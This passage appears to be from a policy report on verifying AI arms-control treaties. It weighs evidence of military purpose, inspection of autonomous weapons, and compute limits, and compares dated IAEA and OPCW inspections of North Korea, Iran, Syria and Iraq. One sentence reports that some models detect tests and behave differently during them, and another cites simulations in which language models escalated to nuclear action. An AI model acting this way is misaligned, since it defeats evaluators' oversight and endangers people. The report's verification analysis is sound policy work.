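Inspecting an undeclared site could take much less time if the treaty bans undeclared clusters, because counting the chips would then be enough to show a violation. Five pairs of inspectors, spending ten seconds on each server, could count all 12,500 servers in about seven hours and test a few dozen chips the next day to confirm they were real. They would still not know whether the state had trained a forbidden model there.

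## How inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI

Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a state trained a large model in a building full of AI chips. If the treaty bans military AI, they still have to show that the model has a military purpose. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so a civilian project might have used the same chips and produced the same model.

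Like AI, uranium has both civilian and military uses, but inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched it, and power stations need much less enrichment than bombs do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no such physical difference between a permitted computation and a forbidden one.

The same model can often do both civilian and military work. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could help army medics decide whom to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence reports. Altmann notes in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that in a finished weapon, too, the difference may lie only in the software.

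Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why agreements to limit a technology are harder to reach when its civilian and military versions look alike. States then need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to verify the limit. Those inspections expose more secrets if the technology is also spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. Military and civilian AI look alike, and AI is spread throughout both sectors.

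The setting in which AI is used leaves evidence of whether its purpose is military or civilian. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is impossible because the two are identical technologies used in different settings. Hickey rates how well outsiders can tell civilian from military use at each stage of development: very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, medium for software and high for hardware. A project's purpose becomes clearer as the AI gets closer to a weapon, so the best evidence tends to appear late in development.

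### Why AI has no equivalent of the neutron test

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at a US government laboratory, compare AI with two Soviet missiles that inspectors had to tell apart under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The security news site Help Net Security summarised their paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, in a June 2026 article, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

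The treaty banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators feared that some might conceal an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, inspectors measured the fast neutrons coming out of the canister, because three warheads produce a different pattern from a single warhead.

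To set a benchmark, an American team measured missiles of both types at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. A missile passed if its later reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened even if every reading was normal. A visit lasted at most 24 hours and the team wrote its final report on site, so the finding took about a day. The two governments had taken two years after signing the treaty to agree on the procedure.

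Fujimoto and Benz argue that this worked because both sides could check a physical measurement against an agreed standard. They see no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. Some researchers try to work out a model's reasoning from its internal calculations, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz also cite an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, behavior that an inspector could not have predicted by reading their weights.

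They are right that AI lacks such a test, but they expect more from one than the neutron test provided. The neutron readings distinguished two known objects because negotiators had found one measurable difference between them, but the readings did not show what the Soviet Union intended to do with a missile.

AI work produces physical signals, such as power and network readings, that can help inspectors recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) adds measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden within declared ordinary use. Inspectors could not tell from any of these signals whether a new image-recognition model was meant for hospitals or missiles.

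### What could show a model's purpose

Without a single decisive measurement, inspectors have to build a case from records, equipment and testimony.

Inspectors could start with a model's training data, although most of the data would reveal little about the model's purpose. Developers first train a foundation model on a very large general collection, which will probably include military history and descriptions of weapons whatever the model is for. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. Hickey expects this second set to reveal more about the developer's aims. Thousands of labelled pictures of a neighbour's missile launchers would show that someone wanted the model to recognise them, though the purpose could still be lawful, such as monitoring an arms treaty. Finding no such examples is weak evidence of innocence, because fine-tuning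 takes little computing power and the state could do it later in another building.

Test records show what the developers wanted the model to do and whether it succeeded. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, the log of a trial in which a drone chose its target and fired without approval would be close to proof of a violation. The innocent explanation would be that engineers were testing a safety lock, in which case the log should show that the lock stopped the shot or that they fixed the fault afterwards.

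Inspectors could also test the model themselves, but testing what it can do would not show what it is for. Hickey notes that long-term planning is as useful to a business as to a general. A poor result would not rule out a military purpose either, because some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them.

A connection to a weapon or command system is stronger evidence of military use. Military hardware is more specialised than a foundation model, and software that passes a model's output to a missile launcher has few civilian uses. Inspectors would still need to know what the connection carries and how the weapon uses it. It might carry only maintenance warnings, or the launcher might not act on the model's recommendation until an officer confirmed it.

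Contracts, funding and staff mainly show who is working with whom. According to Help Net Security, the arms maker Anduril works with OpenAI, the arms maker Lockheed Martin with Meta, and the defence software company Palantir with Microsoft. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also have large civilian businesses. A defence ministry may pay an AI company for translation or payroll software, and the company may hire a former military officer to protect its network.

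Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* adds that defence agencies look for military uses in civilian technology whose developers intended none. Military funding might therefore show what a defence ministry hopes for rather than what the developer has built. A contract that specifies how quickly the product must select targets would be much stronger evidence of military development than the payment alone.

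How much a piece of evidence should count depends on how often it would turn up in an innocent project:

odds after = odds before × (share of forbidden projects with this evidence ÷ share of permitted projects with it)

Suppose inspectors start with odds of 1 to 4 that a project is forbidden (all figures are invented). They find a defence contract, which 90% of forbidden projects and 45% of permitted ones have. That doubles the odds to 1 to 2, so the project is still probably permitted. They then find a kind of test log that 50% of forbidden projects and 1% of permitted ones have. The odds rise fiftyfold to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. This calculation is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the contract paid for the test, the inspectors would be partly counting the same fact twice.

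In practice nobody knows these percentages, so two honest inspectors could reach different conclusions from the same file. Inspectors had much less room to disagree about a neutron reading, because the treaty parties had already agreed on what it would mean.

### How to inspect a weapon for AI

For a ban on autonomous weapons, the best evidence would be in the weapon itself. Inspectors would first need a standard for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous, but *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says none is universally accepted.

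A treaty might also allow exceptions. In a working paper, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) would permit an automatic response where people could not react in time, but never against human targets. Inspectors who found an automatic firing mode would then have to establish when it could operate and against which targets.

*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) reports the common objection that inspectors would have to read the weapon's software, which no army would allow, and that even well-documented code is hard to interpret. The most detailed answer is in *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon that are relevant to the ban.

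A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, fuel, targeting and firing. Under the CSET proposal, the state would keep most of them closed as "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that these contain AI. The state would open the parts the treaty regulates, such as the firing mechanism, as "verification zones". Inspectors would then trace every route a command to fire could take. The weapon would pass if every route led through open zones to a human operator, but if one led back to a closed zone, inspectors would have to conclude that AI might be able to fire the weapon.

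The state could separate the zones physically, with no wire or radio link between them. It could also send all commands through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. A checkpoint might let the navigation AI send target coordinates but block it from sending the command to fire. Inspectors would have to read only this program instead of all of the drone's code.

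The proposal answers much of the objection about secrecy, but few existing weapons could pass such an inspection without being redesigned, because their subsystems are closely interconnected. Mittelsteadt expects the redesign to happen gradually as armies introduce new models. He also warns that checkpoints could slow a weapon down and that opening its software could help hackers.

A checkpoint can confirm that the command came from the control station, but a program there could have sent it instead of a person, so inspectors would have to examine the station as well. An operator who took less than a second to approve each of the AI's suggestions would also pass this check, although few people would call that human control.

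Inspectors could look for AI chips instead of examining software. If the firing mechanism contains none and isn't connected to a subsystem that does, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this as a quick first check because looking at chips reveals fewer secrets than reading code. It works best on large, expensive weapons that need fast processing. It is less reliable for small drones, because ordinary processors can also run AI and may be fast enough for them.

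Another Lawfare article applies similar reasoning to drones that investigators recover after an attack. It treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, which seems too confident for small drones given Mittelsteadt's warning. A drone with no way to receive remote commands very likely operated by itself. An AI chip alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because it might only steady the camera.

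### What happens after the inspectors leave

An inspection establishes only what a weapon could do that day, because the army can load different software the next morning. Mittelsteadt describes three ways to detect a change, and none of them requires inspectors to keep a readable copy of the code:

- Inspectors could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and compare it with a new one at the next visit. A device in the weapon could also compute the fingerprint from time to time and transmit it.
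- The state could give inspectors a scrambled version of the code that works normally but that nobody can easily read. When Mittelsteadt wrote, experts could break the best scrambling methods in about a day.
- A sensor could record the faint electromagnetic radiation that the weapon's electronics emit, known as Van Eck radiation, and report any unfamiliar pattern. In a study with a similar method, researchers detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But components change as they age, and power lines or radar jamming could cause false alarms.

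These methods show that the software has changed, but not whether the change is forbidden. Armies update weapons to fix faults and respond to new threats, so inspectors would have to return after each update or accept the state's explanation. A device that transmits from a weapon could also reveal the weapon's position, so an army would probably switch the device off in wartime.

Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself. He and Gubrud instead propose checking after an attack whether a human controlled it. Later software updates do not undermine this check, because the attack has already happened. However, the check is useless against a programme that has not yet used its weapons, and a state could make a decisive advance before its first attack.

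Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the rule into the weapon's AI chip, so that the chip blocks forbidden work. They call the idea speculative, partly because an army could replace the chip when war broke out. It would also be hard for a chip to detect that it was controlling a drone, and harder still to detect whether the drone was delivering parcels or bombs.

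### Research that needs very little compute

A ban on specified research raises the same problem earlier, when there may be no weapon to examine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how states could verify such a ban, although it concerns research that makes AI more capable in general rather than military research. It cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with less than the capacity of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total.

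At the speed assumed in earlier examples, eight H100s, which fit into a single server, would perform 10²¹ operations in about three and a half days. The draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, where Scher works, would require states to declare only clusters of more than 16 H100s, so a laboratory could complete such an experiment without owning a cluster it had to report. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

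Developers report that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so a secret laboratory would eventually want more chips. One of Scher's 28 verification methods relies on this need. Inspectors would review the code for training runs in monitored data centres and look for techniques that were unknown before the ban. If they found one, someone might have developed it in secret. Inspectors could not detect a technique that the state used only in hidden data centres, and the review would help less with military research whose results run on small equipment.

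Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective sources of information on secret projects. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance leading AI systems, so agencies could concentrate on them. To encourage whistleblowers, a treaty could copy the US financial regulator's programme, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers' families. In declared laboratories, software could check code and experiment records for forbidden work and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious.

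Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer people, so it would have fewer potential witnesses, and hidden chips would become even more important. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem.

Experiments on military AI may be easier to notice when they involve physical tests. A team can test whether 200 drones can divide targets among themselves by simulating the attack on a few chips, but an army will probably want to fly the drones before relying on the result. The research may be nearly finished by the time those flights take place.

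### A ban on purposes or a limit on compute

The case for banning particular uses of AI is that it targets the weapons that worry governments without restricting hospitals and translators. *AI and Arms Control*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, argues that a ban on all military AI is infeasible because the technology is widely available, but that prohibiting specific uses has potential. It cites the ban on blinding lasers, which has worked well although lasers have many other uses. Such a ban can also cover small, cheap weapons.

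Developing an autonomous weapon is harder to prove than using a blinding laser. Blinding someone causes a visible injury, but an army can develop an autonomous weapon for years without harming anyone. Fujimoto and Benz compare this problem to that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Laboratories that could produce a biological weapon also do ordinary research, and they belong to many governments and companies.

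Under a compute limit, inspectors check how much computing power is used rather than what the AI is for. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) argues that such a limit is reasonable to verify for now, because a very large training run can leave evidence before the model is finished. Early evidence matters if inspectors are to stop a programme in time. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who held that effective verification must detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit.

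The main objection to a limit that ignores purpose is that it catches large civilian models and misses small weapon systems. Hickey notes that the AI armies use today tends to need much less compute than leading civilian models. If training a drone to recognise tanks took 10²⁰ operations (an invented figure), that would be a millionth of the 10²⁶ limit used earlier, and a server with eight H100s could do it in about nine hours.

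Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit on training as algorithms improve. Daley points out that this limit does not cover abilities that some models gain by calculating for longer when they answer a question.

Fujimoto and Benz propose a compromise, a compute limit for military AI alone. They suspect that compute predicts danger more reliably in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. Hickey's observation that armies use small models is a reason to doubt it. Inspectors would also still have to decide which computations were military before they could add them up. The limit would be easier to apply to chips on military bases, but an army could then move its work to a civilian data centre.

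The table compares how soon inspectors could get a technical result. The times for the two compute rules come from the earlier estimates for a site with 100,000 H100s. The times for the purpose rules are rough judgements, because nobody has tried such an inspection.

| Rule | What inspectors must show | Time after entering the site |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared clusters | The chips are there and work | About 2 days |
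| No training above a compute limit | Records leave too much computation unexplained | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| No AI control of firing, in weapons built with open zones | A command to fire can come from a closed zone | Days to weeks |
| No AI control of firing, in existing weapons | Software, test logs or witnesses reveal an autonomous mode | Months, or never |

As the third row suggests, inspectors could check a purpose rule faster if the treaty required every new armed drone to have an open firing mechanism and a checkpoint. A drone without them would be a violation whatever its software did, just as chips in an undeclared building would be. Armies would first have to redesign their weapons, which would take years. The rule would not apply to command systems or laboratories, where inspectors would still depend on documents and witnesses.

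## How long past inspections took to reach a finding

Past inspections for nuclear and chemical weapons are the best guide to how long a finding on banned AI would take, because the IAEA, the UN and the OPCW left dated records. In the six cases below, a finding took between 26 days and almost five years, except in Iraq, where a war began before inspectors could reach one.

The table counts days from the cue. For the chemical attacks at Ghouta and Douma in Syria, the cue is the attack itself. For the suspected Syrian reactor that Israel bombed on 6 September 2007, the cue is the United States giving the IAEA its evidence on 24 April 2008. For Iraq, it is the Security Council's order for new inspections on 8 November 2002. The last column covers only Security Council sanctions, because a government can impose its own without waiting for inspectors.

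| Case | Cue | Cue to first access | Cue to finding | Finding to first UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | July 1992 | Already in the country; 45–75 days to a disputed site | 244–274 days (1 April 1993) | 4,944 days (14 October 2006) |
| Iran's enrichment programme | 14 August 2002 | 191 days | 1,137 days (24 September 2005) | 455 days (23 December 2006) |
| Syria's reactor | 24 April 2008 | 59 days | 1,141 days (9 June 2011) | None |
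| Iraq | 8 November 2002 | 19 days | None; inspectors left after 130 days | Already under sanctions |
| Ghouta: was it a chemical attack? | 21 August 2013 | 5 days | 26 days (16 September 2013) | None |
| Douma: was it a chemical attack? | 7 April 2018 | 14 days | 328 days (1 March 2019) | None |
| Douma: who did it? | 7 April 2018 | 14 days | 1,756 days (27 January 2023) | None |

### Why Ghouta took only 26 days

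On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström had arrived in Damascus three days earlier to investigate smaller attacks. Syria agreed on 25 August to let the team into Ghouta, and the inspectors went the next day, although snipers fired on their convoy. In three days of fieldwork they interviewed more than 50 people, collected 30 environmental samples and took blood from survivors. About 85% of the blood samples tested positive for sarin. On 16 September the UN published the team's conclusion that there was "clear and convincing evidence" of a sarin attack.

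The 26 days do not include the wait before the inspectors arrived. Syria's own government had asked for an investigation on 20 March, after an attack near Aleppo, and then argued with the UN about which places the team could visit. The inspectors arrived 151 days after the request. If they had still been waiting abroad in August, the same argument might have delayed them again. In 151 days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete five of the 29-day training runs in the earlier invented example.

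At Douma, another suburb of Damascus, OPCW inspectors reached the site of the attack after 14 days, only nine days later than their colleagues had reached Ghouta, but their report took about ten months longer, partly because of the chemical involved. Sarin breaks down into substances with few innocent sources, while chlorine gas disperses quickly and leaves compounds that can also come from household bleach. The inspectors therefore needed toxicologists to interpret the victims' symptoms, and engineers to calculate whether two gas cylinders could have fallen through the roofs of the buildings where they were found. They concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine.

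Neither team had authority to name the attacker. The UN and the OPCW had earlier run a joint team that could, but Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017, a few months before the Douma attack. In June 2018, OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to give the OPCW this power. Its new investigators took up the Douma case in January 2021. Two years later they reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Identifying the attacker therefore took more than five times as long as establishing that a chemical attack had occurred, mostly because no one was assigned to do it until 2021.

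### When a state refuses access

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992. It admitted separating a little plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the leftover waste. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), in July 1992 the results began to contradict the declaration.

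The plutonium and the waste should have matched if they came from the same operation, but they did not. Hans Blix, then the agency's head, compared them to two gloves from different pairs when he briefed the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more waste and more plutonium somewhere, but the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium was grams or kilograms.

Blix explained that waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The agency wanted samples from two sites that looked like waste stores. In September 1992 two officials briefly visited one, apparently a single-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed the second site being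 covered with earth, its road erased and trees planted on top.

The IAEA spent months informally asking North Korea for another visit. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after the request. The Board could act this quickly because denying access was itself a breach of the safeguards agreement, so it did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium.

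A finding of this kind does not answer the original question. In May 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how long it had been there, much as a data centre operator might wipe the logs. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records a 2000 estimate that verifying the original declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea never allowed the work to begin.

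### What physical evidence could still prove

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, asked Iran about them in September and arranged a visit for October. The visit did not take place until February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran then acknowledged two plants for enriching uranium with centrifuges, but denied ever testing the centrifuges with nuclear material.

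Inspectors doubted that anyone could develop centrifuges that way. They asked to take samples at a Tehran workshop that had made centrifuge parts, and Iran at first refused. It let them see parts of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not allow sampling until August. According to a second IAEA report under the same title, dated 10 November 2003, the samples contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared.

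Another discrepancy was that 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas were missing from a cylinder, which Iran blamed on leaking valves. In October it admitted that it had used the gas to test centrifuges at the same workshop. By then it had also acknowledged 18 years of centrifuge development. Iran had obstructed the inspectors for six months, which delayed the evidence but did not destroy it.

Syria went further and removed a whole building within seven weeks of Israel bombing it, taking away equipment, demolishing the ruins and burying what was left. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and Syria refused all further access. They found uranium and graphite particles, but the graphite particles were too small to show whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor.

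The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) explains how the agency made up for missing evidence. Images from before the bombing showed a building about the same size as a North Korean reactor, and images from just afterwards showed internal structures that a reactor would need. The pumps at the site could supply enough river water to cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. Syria claimed that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant, but it did not install a pipe connecting them to the plant until after the bombing.

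On 24 May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It noted that absolute proof is impossible in such cases and that inspectors have to draw reasonable inferences from everything they know. The Board accepted this standard and found Syria in non-compliance 16 days later.

The same report describes a smaller case that moved quickly once Syria cooperated. In 2008 inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a research reactor in Damascus, and Syria had given several explanations that did not fit the evidence. Syria kept the bombed site closed throughout, but in March 2011 it agreed to let inspectors visit a related plant at Homs. They took samples there on 1 April, and by 24 May the agency regarded Syria's latest explanation as consistent with its evidence. The question had been open for almost three years, but it took 53 days to settle once inspectors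 could take the samples they needed.

### Delay after the facts were known

In Iran's case, 60% of the time between the cue and the finding passed after the agency had described the violation in writing. The agency listed the breaches in its report of 10 November 2003, and the Board based its finding of non-compliance on them 684 days later, in its resolution of 24 September 2005 (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2005).

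The Board had reason to wait because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended its enrichment work in November 2003, and a formal finding might have ended the talks. The delay therefore secured a partial freeze of the programme. After Iran restarted some of the work in August 2005, the Board voted for a finding within weeks, with 22 states in favour, Venezuela against and 12 abstaining. But it did not set a date for reporting Iran to the Security Council. The British government, speaking for the EU, openly described this as a deferral (Iran Watch, *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution*, 2005).

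The report to the Council followed in February 2006. The Council's president issued a statement on 29 March, and on 31 July the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium (UN Security Council, *Resolution 1696 (2006)*). It imposed sanctions on 23 December (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006)). None of these steps depended on new proof of the original breaches.

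In the other nuclear cases, the finding led to even less. Forty days after the Board's finding on North Korea, the Security Council only called on the country to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining (United Nations). The Council imposed sanctions more than 13 years later, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, with Russia and China voting against, but the Council took no action.

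The delay also depended on what the Board had to decide. It took three years to establish that Iran had broken its reporting duties by failing to declare material and facilities, but thirteen to establish a military purpose. In November 2003 the agency had seen no evidence linking the undeclared material and facilities to a weapons programme. It did not report until December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

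### Iraq, where the war came first

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors destroyed many of them but left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and could not return for four years. By late 2002 the US government was claiming that Iraq had rebuilt its arsenal, and the Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Few people expected much from the new inspections. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, attributed this to Iraq's history of thwarting inspections.

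Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. Blix now led the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA looked for nuclear work. UNMOVIC reported to the Council that it gave no notice of its visits and nearly always got in promptly (Acronym Institute). It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

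On 7 March 2003, Blix told the UN Security Council that the remaining work would take months, rather than weeks or years (United Nations). ElBaradei expected to complete a thorough assessment of Iraq's nuclear capabilities "in the near future" (PBS, 2003). UNMOVIC made its last inspections ten days later, on 17 March. Its staff left on 18 March, and the invasion began on 19 March (Blix, 2003).

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the US government had set up to search for banned weapons, reported that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. More than 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed. A few more months of inspections would have done little harm by comparison, particularly since the inspectors were already in the country and could have noticed large-scale weapons production.

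Those months might still not have produced a clear verdict. UNMOVIC had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples by mid-February, and the results so far agreed with Iraq's declarations (UNMOVIC). But its list of unresolved questions was no shorter when inspections ended. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret without keeping adequate records, so it could not prove that they were gone. A government that deletes the logs of a permitted training run could likewise be unable to prove that the run was permitted.

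### When air strikes followed a finding

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel had prepared the operation for months, so the vote probably did not cause it, but the sequence shows that military action can follow a finding before sanctions do. UN sanctions on Iran returned only in late September, after European governments used a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal.

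The strikes damaged buildings and ended inspections that were still producing information. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due there on the day the attack began. More than a year later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, as Libnanews reported in *Iran* (2026). The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the war started, but it has not been able to determine since then how much remains or where it is.

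By late June 2025 the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). They later resumed work at undamaged facilities (TRT World, *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*), but a second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. When the Council met in October, Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda.

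The agency reported on 13 November that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to Iran's other nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, said on 18 November that he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, though he had no proof of a diversion to weapons either (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The bombing may have set the programme back, but it also left outsiders knowing less about what remained.

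### Who employs the inspectors

Accused states often attack the inspectors' independence. When North Korea refused the special inspection in 1993, it claimed that IAEA officials had joined a hostile country's plot against it. Iraq made a similar complaint, which turned out to be partly true.

The first UN inspectorate in Iraq, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), borrowed most of its experts from governments, which continued to pay them. This was practical because few countries had people who understood missiles and biological weapons, but it meant the experts also had a loyalty outside the UN. From 1996 the inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials were hiding weapons. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that US intelligence had used the operation to spy on Iraq's military and leadership for its own purposes.

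Iraq had obstructed inspections long before this and had plenty to hide in the early years, so the spying does not explain all of its resistance. But the spying gave Iraq a credible reason to keep inspectors out and helped end UNSCOM. In December 1999, the Security Council created UNMOVIC to replace it. Blix (2003) told the Council in *Disarming Iraq* that almost three years passed before UNMOVIC's inspectors could enter the country.

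UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue that the UN controlled. Governments could give it intelligence but were not supposed to receive any in return. The IAEA also employs its own inspectors and pays them mainly from contributions its members owe under a fixed scale. According to Grossi, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year and visited over 1,400 facilities. Most of those visits are routine, which makes it harder for a state to claim the agency is singling it out. A state can still influence who inspects it, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

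The IAEA's past cases show how inspectors can use tips from governments without depending on them. In North Korea, the agency first became suspicious because of its own samples, and only then asked to see the two sites that another country's intelligence had pointed to. During visits in September 1992, its officials had already dismissed a different suspected site as non-nuclear. In Syria, the agency compared images supplied by two governments with commercial satellite pictures and a radar image it had bought itself.

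Checking evidence can also clear the accused. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency received letters that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that they were not authentic. ElBaradei reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion. An AI inspectorate would have to check leaked training logs just as sceptically.

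Intelligence can also reach inspectors too late. The IAEA complained that it had received no timely information about the Syrian reactor and that Israel had bombed it before inspectors could establish the facts. The United States gave the agency its evidence 231 days after the bombing, when the building no longer existed.

Independent inspectors can still disagree. In 2019 someone leaked a paper by an OPCW engineer who doubted that the Douma cylinders had fallen from an aircraft. The organization's leadership stood by the official report, and its later investigators considered other explanations before they blamed the Syrian air force. But Russia and Syria used the leak to attack the whole investigation. Publishing serious dissent together with the reasons for rejecting it would probably have done less damage.

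Staffing would be especially difficult for AI inspections. Many of the people who can interpret a large training run work for leading American and Chinese companies. Borrowing them would repeat UNSCOM's mistake, but an inspectorate staffed only by outsiders might fail to understand the evidence. The inspectorate could instead hire specialists permanently, at competitive salaries, and bar them from returning to a rival for several years. This would be expensive, and hiring would need to start long before the first cue.

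### Which lessons apply to AI

Syria is a better comparison for AI than Iran, because deleted files leave no residue like the uranium in Iran's workshop. Inspectors in Syria relied partly on pumps, pipes and electrical equipment as evidence. Cooling systems and power lines could likewise show that an emptied building had been a data centre, though not what had been trained there.

The long investigation of Iran was tolerable because Iran's nuclear programme was slow. Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years when it admitted doing so, and it still had not built a bomb when the Security Council imposed sanctions three years later. AI training runs may last only weeks, so an AI treaty cannot allow a board to spend 684 days considering a report that already describes the violation.

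One remedy would be to let the inspectorate's finding take effect automatically unless a large majority of member states rejects it within a few days. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this principle for inspection requests. Powerful governments would dislike automatic findings because they would lose the chance to bargain over the result. Bargaining with Iran did produce a suspension, but an AI treaty could get the same benefit by requiring a suspect site to shut down its chips during the investigation. Inspectors could verify the shutdown with power readings and seals, without first determining how the chips had been used.

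North Korea's case also supports a fixed deadline for access, like the one in the later Iran deal. Governments would have to decide in advance whether refusing access was enough to justify sanctions, because a refusal would prove obstruction but not a forbidden programme. They should also agree on what standard of proof a finding must meet. "Clear and convincing evidence", "very likely" and "reasonable grounds" were all acceptable in past cases, and a state that expects to lose will argue for a stricter standard.

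Inspectors may need to find out who is responsible for the work in a data centre even though, unlike a rocket, it cannot be fired across a border. A state could rent chips abroad through a private company and deny any connection with the work. Inspectors might then establish within weeks that someone had broken a compute limit and still need months to identify the government behind it from financial records and testimony. After the Douma attack, the OPCW first had to obtain the authority to investigate who was responsible, and an AI inspectorate should have that authority from the start.

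## How soon sanctions could slow an AI programme

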